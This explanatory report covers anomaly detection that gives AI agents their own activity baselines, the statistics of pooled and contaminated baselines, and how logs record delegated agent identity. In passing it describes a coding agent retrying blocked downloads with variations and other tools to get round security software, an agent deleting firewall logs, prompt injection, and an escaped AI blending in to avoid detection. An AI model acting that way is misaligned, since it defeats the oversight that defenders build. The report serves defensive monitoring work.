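# Separating human records from AI agent records to detect anomalies

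## What a baseline is and what separating records is meant to achieve

Anomaly detection methods find records that differ from what is usual. Banks apply them to card payments, factories to sensor readings, and security teams to computer and network logs. All of these methods compare new activity with a baseline, which is a description of normal activity built from past records. In offices, baselines have mostly described people's activity, such as when they sign in, which files they open and how much data they move. AI agents now sign in, open files and write code in the same systems, and some security vendors and government agencies propose giving agents their own baselines so that unusual agent behaviour stands out. Whether this improves detection is an open question, and it is easily confused with the separate question of whether anyone can tell an agent's records from a person's.

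### From past records to an alert

To monitor an employee's file reads on a shared drive, a detector summarizes the account's past records, often from a couple of weeks. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark in which language models investigate a simulated company, gives one office role an average of nine file events a day, with a standard deviation of three (roughly, the typical distance of a day's count from the average). The simplest score for a new day with x reads is its distance from the average in standard deviations, (x − 9) / 3. A day with 12 reads scores 1, and a day with 40 scores a little over 10. If the security team sets the threshold at 3, any day with more than 18 reads raises an alert.

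Detectors in practical use summarise more than a daily count. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the bank Wells Fargo that keeps a 14-day record of each user's applications, network addresses, devices, login success rate and kinds of request. A new login gets a higher score if the device or address is new for that user, or if the user rarely works at that hour. The method also compares each user with colleagues in the same role, because a user's own history cannot show whether that history is unusual. For example, an employee who has copied 60 files every day since joining would look normal against their own history, even if the rest of the department copies far fewer.

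New accounts have little history, so the method also uses the baseline for the account's role. With n events on record, the account's own baseline gets the weight n / (n + κ) and the role's baseline gets the rest, where κ is a number the team chooses. If κ is 100, an employee with 25 recorded events is judged 20% on personal history and 80% on the role. This is sensible for a new employee, but it is awkward for a new AI agent if nobody has kept agent records separate, because the only role baselines available are then human ones.

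The threshold usually depends on how many alerts people can review. If the detector scores 10,000 events a day and analysts can review 20 alerts, Ghantasala and colleagues would set the threshold so that only the top 0.2% of scores trigger alerts. According to IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?*, many tools instead add small oddities to a running risk score for each user and alert when the total passes a limit. Both methods flag anomalies, which are records that depart from the baseline by more than a set threshold, whether or not they are harmful.

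In misuse detection, recall is the share of misuse records that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged records that are misuse. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all records that are misuse. Suppose an office has 1,000 accounts and an intruder is using one of them. A detector that flags 90% of misused accounts and only 1% of innocent ones will still raise about ten false alarms for that one intruder, so its precision is about 8%.

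Baselines can also become unreliable through contamination or drift. Contamination means records in a baseline that do not belong there, such as unmarked agent records in a human baseline. IBM gives the example of a vendor that simulates data breaches for customers so often that its own tool learns to treat a breach as normal. Ghantasala and colleagues guard against contamination by keeping flagged events out of the baseline until someone resolves them. Drift is change over time in what normal activity looks like. The cloud provider AWS warns that a baseline frozen on the day an agent goes live will eventually make every day look anomalous, and it recommends weekly updates for agents still under development. However, frequent updates also give bad records more chances to enter the baseline.

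### The alternative: rules for known trouble

A rule needs no history because it describes a pattern that defenders already know to be bad, such as a script that decrypts the passwords stored in a browser, and fires whenever that pattern appears. Rules miss attacks that no rule describes yet, including intruders who just log in. The Hacker News (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, because attackers were using valid passwords and ordinary tools.

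Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* gave the baseline approach its general form. Its premise was that people who break into a system, or abuse it from the inside, use it abnormally, and that this can be detected in audit records. The model has subjects who act, objects such as files that they act on, a record of each action, and statistical profiles of how subjects normally use objects. A record that departs from its profile produces an anomaly record. The model does not depend on a particular computer or a particular weakness, and many later systems followed it. The subject was normally a person at a terminal, but Denning also allowed for a process acting on a user's behalf, which describes many current AI agents fairly well.

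Anomaly detection has a mixed record. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) draws on expert interviews to study how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped control. One expert called anomaly detection the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before. Another judgement from the interviews was that signatures written by people have historically worked better than automated anomaly flags.

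*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested both kinds of detector in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Rules for 29 known-bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%. A method that combined many weak signals, and gave more weight to those that rarely fire, found 49% with at most ten false alarms a day. This result does not clearly favour baselines, because the better method also used signals from rules.

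Detectors do worse on real logs. Canale and Ghantasala et al. both used login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that include a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attackers. Canale's detectors found the red team within the ten-a-day budget only once. The detector of Ghantasala et al. had a 0.73 chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless event, where guessing would give 0.5. Simple comparison methods reached 0.76. Proposals for a better baseline are therefore trying to improve detectors that are not very strong.

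### What an AI agent leaves behind

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and tools carry them out. The model works in a loop, reading the result of each action before it chooses the next. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis of the security company's data from June 2026, describes an example. OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official site with a Windows utility that attackers also often use. Sophos' software blocked the attempt. The agent tried again a second later with a different output path, then tried several more variations. About ten minutes after the first attempt, it switched to another utility, which Sophos also blocked.

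Like a busy user, an agent leaves entries in system logs for programs started, files read, connections opened and sign-ins. The account named in these entries varies. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes a Microsoft scheme that gives each managed agent its own directory identity, with named owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. Many other agents run under the account of the person who started them.

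In code repositories, the unit is the commit, a saved change with an author, a time and a message. An agent's commit may carry an attribution mark, which is an explicit sign of origin such as an agent account name or a line in the message that credits the tool, or it may carry only the developer's name.

Documents are the least clear of the three. NHI Mgmt Group, a training provider, mentions short-lived drafts that never become formal records, files that a model has redacted or reformatted, and edits that an agent makes some time after a person approved the trigger. It offers no measurements, but its examples show why "human" or "agent" alone may not describe who wrote a document. Provenance is the broader term for evidence of who or what made a record, with which tool, and on whose behalf.

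### Two questions and four cases

Whether a record came from a person or an agent is a separate question from whether something is wrong with the conduct it records, and answering one leaves the other mostly open.

In an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the second question was answered before part of the first. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's anomaly detection connected several signals and flagged a compromise. When the company published its account on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion, but not whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible, which the detector did not need as an input to flag the compromise.

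*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) classifies about 73,000 AI-related alerts received by customers of the security firm Intezer. Noise made up 94.1% of them, genuine but unexploited risks 5.8%, and real attacks 0.02%, or around 15 alerts. None of the confirmed attacks came from a customer's own agent. The figures come from a vendor and cover alerts, not all agent activity. Still, a team that treated "an agent did it" as a sign of attack would have been wrong almost every time. Dismissing an alert because an agent caused it would also be a mistake. Sophos found agents decrypting browser credentials and writing to the Windows startup folder, and argues that some rules should still trigger on such actions, whether a person or an agent performs them.

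Put the two questions together and a detector may face four rather different situations.

An agent may pass as a person. Suppose the employee's account still reads its normal nine files a day, but now reads one every two hours and forty minutes, even at night, which is not a human rhythm. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) points out that steady automated activity can become statistically normal to a learned model while remaining implausible for a person. The activity may be harmless, as the employee may have set up the agent for a dull task, but an intruder's agent could look the same. One interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* expected a sufficiently advanced AI to blend in altogether.

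A declared agent may misbehave. For example, an agent with its own account might read thousands of contracts a day to summarise them, then one morning start opening salary files. The change of folder helps to detect this, but the volume doesn't, because it was always absurdly high by human standards. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, including CISA, which released it in May (CISA, 2026), gives a similar scenario. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which it has permission to do.

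*Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018), a survey of insider threats, describes an older division of malicious insiders into masqueraders and traitors. A masquerader uses somebody else's account and is likely to stray from that person's habits. A traitor misuses their own account and is harder to detect, because the baseline reflects the traitor's own habits. The survey also covers insiders who do damage unintentionally.

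Unusual activity can also be harmless. LEGION deliberately includes such cases. Its simulated compliance analysts sometimes read files in bulk for good reasons, which can look like data theft. Agents create such cases without anyone intending it. At one of Intezer's customers, a single detection produced 55% of all the alerts rated critical because a developer's coding agent was setting up its working environment.

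### The proposal as a testable claim

In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, Findlay Whitelaw of Exabeam, a company that sells behavioural analytics, argues for separating human and agent records. Activity at 3 a.m. may be a warning sign in an employee but means little in an agent, so the useful comparison is with that agent's own past. AWS also advises a baseline for each agent, and the joint guidance recommends behavioural baselines for spotting unusual agent activity. This is all advice, some of it from companies with something to sell. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that many security teams still struggle to define normal agent activity, which makes the advice hard to follow.

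A human baseline uses only records that people made. An agent baseline uses only records of one agent or one kind of agent. A pooled baseline mixes human and agent records without distinguishing between them. The argument for separating records is that, for the same number of false alarms, separate baselines catch more real problems than a pooled one.

The condition about false alarms carries most of the weight. Any detector can raise its recall if the team lowers the threshold and puts up with more noise. Canale's measure deals with this: rank the alerts by score, go down the list until the false alarms exceed a fixed number a day, and count the share of attacks found by then. With a budget of ten a day, the claim becomes

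recall with separate baselines at 10 false alarms a day > recall with a pooled baseline at 10 false alarms a day.

The ten have to cover people and agents together. A team that allowed ten for each would be comparing twenty with ten.

A fair test would score the same records with the same method, once with human and agent records separated and once without. The test can still mislead because many detectors already keep a baseline for every account, so an agent with its own account gets its own baseline even if nobody chose to separate the records. Separation could make the most difference where people and agents share an account, or where a detector compares accounts with a group that contains both.

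Higher recall on real logs would be good evidence for the claim, provided that thresholds were fixed beforehand and the cases to be found included misuse by both people and agents. The test should also include types of attack not used for tuning, because a gain on familiar attacks alone would prove little. In Canale's simulation, the complete system found 57% to 61% of attacks of familiar types but only 17% of attacks of types held back from tuning. The records also need two independent labels, one for who acted and one for whether anything was wrong. A classifier that tells agents from people with 99% accuracy would supply the first label but no evidence about the second.

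Several results would count against separating the records. Recall might stay level or fall, perhaps because each baseline is built from fewer records and is less reliable. Separation might improve detection for agents but worsen it as much for people. Or it might help only when every record is correctly labeled as human or agent, and some agent records will be mislabeled as human wherever agents work under employees' accounts.

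## How separation changes what a detector can see

Pooling the records of people and agents widens the baseline, so a session that would stand out within one group can fall within the wider range. In an invented example, a detector counts the files an account reads in an hour and alerts when a session is more than 3 standard deviations from the average.

### Two groups in one baseline

Let p be the share of sessions that agents make. A session picked at random from the pooled record then comes from an agent with probability p and from a person with probability 1 − p, which statisticians call a mixture distribution. People's sessions have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and agents' sessions have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The pooled mean is the weighted average

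μ = (1 − p)μ₁ + pμ₂.

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. It equals the average of the squared counts minus the square of the average count. Within a group the average squared count is σ² + μ², so for the pooled record

σ² = (1 − p)(σ₁² + μ₁²) + p(σ₂² + μ₂²) − μ².

Substituting for μ and collecting the terms that contain the means gives

σ² = (1 − p)σ₁² + pσ₂² + p(1 − p)(μ₂ − μ₁)².

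The first two terms average the groups' own variances. The last term comes entirely from the gap between the two means and grows with the square of that gap.

Suppose people read an average of 20 files an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, while agents read an average of 400, with a standard deviation of 100. Agents account for 30% of sessions. The pooled mean is 134 files an hour, but hardly any sessions, human or agent, are near it. Variation within the groups contributes 3,070 to the pooled variance, and the gap between their means contributes 30,324. The pooled standard deviation is therefore about 183, and roughly nine tenths of the variance comes from the gap.

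Suppose a person's account reads 200 files in an hour. On the human baseline, it scores (200 − 20) / 10 = 18. On the pooled baseline, it scores (200 − 134) / 183, or about 0.4, which is ordinary. The account would have to read more than 680 files in an hour to trigger an alert on the pooled baseline.

An agent that drops to 60 files, perhaps because it keeps failing or because someone has given it a different task, scores −3.4 on its own baseline and −0.4 on the pooled one. The pooled baseline can't flag any drop in activity, since even an agent that reads nothing scores only −0.7. Both baselines flag an agent that jumps to 800 files, which scores 4.0 on its own baseline and 3.6 on the pooled one. Separation therefore helps most with people's accounts and with agents whose activity drops, and helps little with the most active agents.

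A score of 18 still doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong. It also shouldn't be read as a probability, because large scores are more common in real activity counts than a bell curve predicts.

### When agent records leak into the human baseline

Those scores hold only if every record in the human baseline came from a person. If 5% of them came from agents working under employees' accounts, the same formula with p = 0.05 gives a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of about 86. The score for the person's 200-file session then falls from 18 to about 1.9, which is too low to trigger an alert.

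Fairly ordinary labelling errors can cause this. If agents make 30% of sessions and the labels miss 12% of those agent sessions, 5% of the records in the human baseline come from agents. Even missing 5% of the agent sessions lowers the score to 3.

The mean and the standard deviation are fragile because a few distant records can move them a long way. The median, the middle value once the counts are sorted, hardly moves. The matching measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD): take each record's distance from the median, then take the median of those distances. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it agree with the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, so the robust score is

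(x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

If 5% of the records in the human baseline come from agents, the median is 20.7, the scaled MAD is about 10.7, and the session of 200 files still scores about 17. The table gives that session's score at other levels of contamination, assuming the counts in both groups are bell-shaped.

| Agent records in the human baseline | Score from mean and standard deviation | Score from median and MAD |
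|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 1% | 4.4 | 17.8 |
| 2% | 3.1 | 17.5 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| 45% | 0.0 | 4.2 |

Statisticians compare such estimates by their breakdown point, the smallest share of bad records that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. A single bad record can do this to the mean if it is extreme enough. The median's breakdown point is 50%, because the middle value must lie within the range of the genuine records as long as they are the majority. The MAD has the same breakdown point for the same reason. Bad records can still make both estimates inaccurate below 50%, and at 45% contamination the score has lost more than three quarters of its size.

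The 30% row is the pooled record from the first example. The person's account still scores 9.5 there because the median and MAD describe the majority of records, which here come from people. Agents need a separate baseline, because on this one an ordinary agent session of 400 files scores about 20, so every healthy agent triggers an alert, while the agent that has dropped to 60 files scores 1.9 and looks normal. If agents come to make more than half of the records, the median will describe agents instead of people.

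### Scoring against a peer group

Peer-group scoring compares an account with similar accounts over the same period. The groups are often small, which makes the mean even more sensitive to outliers. For example, six accounts in a team of seven might read 14, 17, 19, 20, 22 and 26 files in an hour, while the seventh, run by an agent, reads 400. The mean is 74 and the standard deviation is 144, so the agent's account scores 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. Its score would still be 2.27 if it read a million files, because its own count inflates the standard deviation. In a group of n accounts, no score can exceed (n − 1) / √n, which is 2.27 for seven accounts.

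Ghantasala and colleagues use the median and MAD for their peer scores instead. In the team of seven, the median is 20 and the MAD is 3, which gives the agent's account a score of about 85. Their formula also adds a small constant to the denominator, because a group with no spread has a MAD of zero. The size of that constant could matter a good deal for agents. If more than half of a group run the same job and read the same number of files, the MAD is zero, and one extra file can produce an enormous score if the constant is too small.

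In the test on the Los Alamos logins, peer scores had a mixed effect. The test had 60 cases in which an account took part in the simulated attack on a given day. The full detector placed seven of these cases among its ten highest scores for the day, compared with five when peer scores were removed. But removing them improved its overall ranking from 0.73 to 0.77, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The data contained no job roles, so the peer groups were eight clusters of accounts with similar activity, which may not be the groups a company would choose.

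### Where separate baselines add little

If agents read 25 files an hour on average and people 20, both with a standard deviation of 10, the gap term nearly vanishes. A person's account that reads 60 files in an hour scores 4.0 on the human baseline and 3.8 on the pooled one, so separating the records makes little difference for a feature like this.

Separating human and agent records can help even when their averages are equal, because their spreads may differ. An agent might read 20 files an hour with a standard deviation of only 1, since it runs the same task each time. If it suddenly reads 30, that is 10 standard deviations above average on its own baseline but only 1.2 on a baseline pooled with human records. Analysts therefore need to compare each feature's spread as well as its average. If the two groups match on both, splitting them only leaves fewer records for each baseline.

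A detector with fewer records to learn from raises more false alarms. If session counts follow a bell curve and their mean and standard deviation are known precisely, a threshold of 3 standard deviations above the mean flags about one normal session in 740. If the detector has to estimate both figures from ten sessions, as with a newly deployed agent, it flags about one in 107, roughly seven times as many.

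Wrong labels contaminate the baseline and also cause new sessions to be compared with the wrong baseline. An ordinary agent session of 400 files, mislabelled as human, scores 38 against a clean human baseline and still scores above 4 against the one with 5% agent records. So the same labelling error that hides the person's unusual session also produces alerts about normal agents. Mislabelling human records as agent records does less harm in this example, but with 5% human records in the agent baseline, the agent that dropped to 60 files scores −2.5 instead of −3.4 and no longer triggers an alert.

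### Finding the groups without labels

A detector can get some of the benefit of separation without knowing who made each record. It can fit a mixture model, which assumes that the data come from a few distributions and estimates the mean, spread and share of each from the pooled counts. In the example, the counts for people and agents are so far apart that the model would find the two groups easily.

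The agent that dropped to 60 files would then stand out, because 60 is 4 standard deviations above the people's mean and 3.4 below the agents' mean. The person's account at 200 files would not stand out, because that count is only 2 standard deviations below the agents' mean and the model would treat the session as a slow agent session. Catching it requires also knowing that the account belongs to a person, or at least that it has behaved like a person's account until now.

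Clustering whole accounts by their past activity supplies some of that knowledge. *Attention-Based Self-Supervised Feature Learning for Security Data* (2020) trains one model per cluster for the usual reason that many users have too little data for a model of their own, while a single model doesn't handle the variety among all users well. One cluster contained more anomalies than the others. An analyst may find that useful, but those anomalies also help define what is normal for their cluster. The paper addresses this by noting that normal records still greatly outnumbered them.

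### Group baselines tested against a single one

The closest direct comparisons cover groups of people or kinds of activity, not AI agents. In *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022) used 27 days of Windows sign-ins from one large company. They counted how many different destinations each of 7,504 users signed in to per hour. They fitted a model of normal counts to the first 20 days, then flagged any count in the last seven days that was above the range the model predicted would contain 99% of counts.

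A single baseline for everyone flagged 1.10% of about 440,000 hourly counts, or some 4,800 alerts in a week. Separate baselines for the company's 12 divisions lowered the rate to 0.70%, but so did a single baseline that allowed for the hour and the day of the week. Combining the two lowered it only to 0.63%, so most of the gain from grouping disappeared once the baseline accounted for time. Similarly, a pooled baseline for people and agents might capture much of what separate baselines offer if it included the right extra feature, such as the regularity of an account's actions.

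The lowest rate, 0.57%, came from a model that accounted for the sign-in protocol and used eight clusters that an algorithm formed from sign-in patterns. The same model did slightly worse with the company's own divisions, flagging 0.60%.

These percentages measure only how often the detectors fired. Because the data had no attack labels, a lower rate doesn't show that a detector was better at finding attacks. Hawryluk and colleagues had also removed machine accounts beforehand based on their names, for instance those ending in a dollar sign. This is a simple form of separation by origin, but it would not remove an AI agent working under an employee's name.

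*System Misuse Detection via Informed Behavior Clustering and Modeling* (Adilova, Natious and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to measuring how much separation weakens detection. It used about 15,000 sessions in which 1,400 users managed accounts on a company's login and security server. Security experts sorted the sessions into 13 clusters by purpose, such as unlocking accounts or changing user roles. The team then trained a neural network on each cluster to predict the next action in a session. A session would count as suspicious if it was full of actions to which the network gave a low probability.

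Each cluster's model was compared with two global models. The first was trained on a random sample of sessions as large as the cluster. The cluster models clearly beat it when the clusters were small, so sorted records were better than the same amount of mixed ones. The second was trained on more than 10,000 sessions of all kinds. It beat the models of the small clusters, the smallest of which had only 177 sessions, but the models of the larger clusters did as well or better, even though the largest cluster had only about 3,500 sessions.

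Sorting the records helps, but so does having more of them, so a small group can lose more from the split than it gains. For an agent with a few hundred sessions, a baseline shared among similar agents might work better. The evidence is indirect, because Adilova and colleagues had no real attacks in their data and measured how well the models predicted normal actions.

Their detector also had to assign each new session to a cluster. Sessions longer than average looked like outliers in every cluster, so the team used each session's first 15 actions to choose its cluster. A detector with human and agent baselines has to choose between them in a similar way whenever the account name doesn't show whether a session came from a human or an agent.

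### Experiments with contaminated training data

Several teams have measured how a detector performs when its training data contain the anomalies it is supposed to find. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) added known anomalies to training data in nine increasing amounts, then trained eight detection models with and without a cleaning step. They used ten datasets, which included network attacks, card fraud, heart recordings and images.

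The cleaning step uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce the records it receives. Training stops after ten rounds, while the network is still unstable. During these rounds, reproduction quality tends to fluctuate differently for anomalies than for normal records, so the method removes records with unusual fluctuations. Cleaning raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 11.2% on average.

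Individual models varied widely around the average. On a dataset of simulated military network traffic, cleaning raised the F1 score of a method that compares each record with its nearest neighbours from 0.18 to 0.76. An autoencoder detector scored 0.93 both before and after cleaning, while a method that isolates unusual records through random splits fell from 0.58 to 0.56. The harm from contamination seems to depend at least as much on the detector as on the amount of contamination. Cleaning worked less well once anomalies made up more than about 23% of the training data, and it removed some records even from clean data.

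Some detectors need an estimate of how much of their training data is contaminated. In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave three such detectors wrong estimates on six datasets. Accuracy mostly held up and sometimes improved, but it did not hold up for any of the three on the card fraud data. If the result also applies to agent records, a security team that can't tell whether 2% or 10% of its "human" records come from agents may still be able to use a rough estimate.

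*A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber, 2023) cites earlier work in which about 5% anomalies in the training data was too much for standard training, even with a robust method. The paper's own method trains many models on overlapping parts of the data, then checks how much better they predict a record when it was in their training data. Including a record makes a much larger difference if it is an anomaly, because few other records resemble it. On recordings of industrial machines and data from simulated aircraft engines, this worked about as well as training on clean data. The method can be used without knowing the level of contamination, but it assumes that most records are normal.

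In *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023) keep all the records but give suspicious ones less weight. A record's weight falls as its anomaly score rises, and is one half at the median score. They then retrain the detector with the new weights. This method improved three common types of detector at contamination levels from 0.1% to 31.6%.

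All four studies put anomalies into the training data, though, and ordinary agent records are a different kind of contamination because they may be harmless, numerous and very similar. If an agent has run the same task a thousand times under an employee's account, it leaves a thousand similar records, and each would probably count as normal by the test that Ulmer and colleagues use. Cleaning methods that look for rare, scattered records could therefore leave the agent's records in the human baseline and remove those of a few unusual people instead. Researchers could test this by adding known amounts of agent records to a human baseline, using the nine-step design of Masakuna and colleagues with little change.

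### Rare misuse and the false alarm rate

A higher score for one suspicious session is worth little if the detector also raises too many scores for innocent ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. The reason is the low base rate of intrusions. Lecture slides by Beznosov (2012), in *Intrusion Detection*, reproduce the calculation from the later journal version. A system produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, and two intrusions leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. Imagine a detector that flags all 20 and wrongly flags only one innocent record in 1,000. Its precision is

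20 / (20 + 1,000) ≈ 2%.

With one false alarm per 100,000 innocent records, precision rises to about 66%. At that rate, a detector that catches only 70% of the intrusion records still has a precision of about 58%. Cutting false alarms matters far more here than catching the last few intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considers the problem still unsolved and adds that people in the field often don't appreciate how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. In the Los Alamos test, attack activity made up 0.46% of the cases that Ghantasala and colleagues scored, a high base rate by Axelsson's standards, yet about 95% of their detector's alerts were false.

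Separate baselines have to pass the same test, and the invented example makes them look a little better than they are. Assume again that counts are bell-shaped and that alerts cover both unusually high and unusually low counts. At a threshold of 3, the two separate baselines together flag about one normal session in 370. The pooled baseline's range is so wide that it flags only about one in 1,400, all from busy agents. At the same threshold, separate baselines therefore produce almost four times as many false alarms.

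Raising their threshold to about 3.4 makes the false alarm rates equal. The person's account at 200 files still scores 18, far above the threshold, and the detector still catches the agent at 800 files. The agent that dropped to 60 files is now right at the threshold, and the detector would miss it if the baseline were slightly noisier.

Separate baselines also let a security team choose how to divide its false alarms between people and agents. An even split may not be best. In Fishbein's data on AI-related alerts, none of the confirmed attacks came from a customer's own agent. If misuse by such agents is that rare, analysts who spend half their time on alerts from the agent baseline would find almost nothing but false alarms, even if the baseline describes the agents well.

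## Recording in system logs whether a person or an agent acted

Separate baselines for people and agents need a label on every record, and in system logs that label usually comes from the account name. The name is misleading when an agent uses an employee's credentials. *An agent changed production. The audit log blamed a person*, a blog post by hoop.dev, which sells access controls, describes a typical case. A row in a production database changes at 2 a.m., and the audit log attributes every action of the past hour to one engineer, who was asleep. An agent she had started on Friday afternoon was running queries with her login.

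*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which asked 228 IT and security professionals how their agents are identified when they act. Agents ran under a human user's identity at 31% of organisations, under shared service accounts at 43%, and under their own identities at 36%. Many organisations use several of these methods at once.

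Only 32% of survey respondents said they could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) refers to the other 68% in its title but omits the word "very". In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever had started them. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The answers are respondents' opinions about their logs, and nobody checked the logs.

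### One database change, recorded three ways

Suppose the engineer's agent corrects a customer's address. When the agent starts on her laptop, it picks up her settings, including her database password. The model produces an instruction to update the address, the agent's software passes it to a database tool, and the tool connects with her username and password. The database makes the change and logs the time, her username and the command. It receives no information about the agent, so an investigator can only guess from the timing and content of the commands whether she or the agent sent them.

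The company could instead give the agent its own account. The log entry would then contain the agent's name, and an administrator could withdraw the agent's access without locking out the engineer. But the entry would no longer show who had asked for the change, which matters if thirty engineers share the agent.

A delegation record names both the engineer and the agent acting for her. The engineer signs in to the company's directory, the system that manages its accounts, and agrees to let the agent act for her. The directory issues a token, which is a signed, temporary digital pass. The agent sends this token back with proof of its own identity and receives a new token that identifies the agent, the engineer it is acting for, and its permissions. The database, or a gateway in front of it, verifies the new token and logs both names.

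| | Borrowed credential | Agent's own account | Delegation record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted, according to the log | Engineer | Agent | Agent |
| On whose behalf | Blank | Blank | Engineer |
| What remains unknown | Whether she or the agent acted | Who asked for the change | What exactly she asked for |

The internet standard for exchanging tokens in this way, RFC 8693, was published in 2020. In a delegation token, a field called "sub" identifies the person and a field called "act" identifies the agent. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the "act" fields nest, with the current actor outermost. The standard also allows impersonation, where the new token makes the agent indistinguishable from the person. A company can therefore adopt the standard and still be unable to tell from its logs whether the person or the agent acted. The same happens if the token identifies both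 but the database logs only the person's name.

### What each log needs to contain

The address change can leave entries in three logs, and each needs different fields.

| Log | Fields it needs |
|---|---|
| Directory | Agent's identity, a field marking it as an agent, the person it acts for, the system it may use, its permissions |
| Database | Both identities from the token, the command, the record it changed, the time, whether it succeeded |
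| Agent's own log | Person, machine, agent, model, session, tool, exact command, time, result |

All three also need a shared identifier, such as a session number that travels with the request. Without one, an analyst has to match entries by time, which is unreliable if the engineer and her agent both use the database in the same minute.

These fields show who acted but not why. If hidden instructions on a web page tricked the agent into deleting customer records, an attack known as prompt injection, the log would show the same two names as if the engineer had asked for the deletion. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) therefore recommends that developers and companies using agents also keep information about the system and its tools, which investigators could request. The paper adds that an agent's written reasoning, which public incident databases usually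 lack, could help show how such an attack succeeded.

### Agent identities in Microsoft's directory

Microsoft launched Entra Agent ID in 2025 as a single directory of a company's agent identities. In its audit log, the agentType field is "agenticAppInstance" for an individual agent identity, "agenticApp" for an agent's blueprint, or template, and "agentIDuser" for a user account that belongs to an agent. The blueprintId field links each agent to its blueprint, which could help a security team decide which agents should share a baseline.

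For agents that work on a user's behalf, Microsoft uses a form of delegation called the On-Behalf-Of flow. According to instructions reproduced in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), the developer must authenticate the user, obtain consent for the permissions and then acquire tokens for the systems the agent will use.

Some agents need a user account because they have a mailbox or take part in Teams chats. According to the software company Rencore, each such account has one parent agent identity, a human manager and human sponsors. Microsoft's audit log records these accounts' activity as user events, as it does for employees. A security team that builds its human baseline from all user events would therefore include agents, unless it also filters on agentType. Programs that read the log through Microsoft's interface need an extra request header to receive the "agentIDuser" value.

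Older monitoring rules don't distinguish between people and agents. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* advises companies to update their existing rules, dashboards and alerts because these do not recognise the new agentType values.

The value "notAgentic" covers ordinary users, applications and service accounts, so it does not mean that a human acted. If the engineer's agent signs in with her password, the value is still "notAgentic", because the field describes how the company registered her account, which may differ from who or what is using it.

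Staff may be tempted to lend an agent a person's login when an application has no web API. Microsoft states that agent identities cannot use its sign-in pages and therefore cannot use single sign-on, the usual way employees enter workplace applications. It recommends connecting agents through web APIs instead.

### Standards still under discussion

The US standards agency NIST wants to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a demonstration project that would help access systems distinguish agents from people, connect each agent to specific users and log agents' actions under the agents' own identities. The candidate standards include OAuth, the framework behind the delegation tokens described above, and SPIFFE,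 which gives running programs cryptographic identities so they don't need stored passwords.

The paper raises more questions than it answers, including how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) counts more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, but *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, still lists the project as seeking comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) A NIST blog post based on the comments says that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades.

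In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) makes a similar point about the IETF, which develops internet standards. At its meeting in San Francisco, groups working on OAuth and on the identity of running programs discussed agents, and a separate session covered how to trace delegation to agents. Flanagan also asks what identifying an agent means for the person behind it. A log that names both the engineer and her agent helps an investigator more, but it also records in more detail what she uses the agent for.

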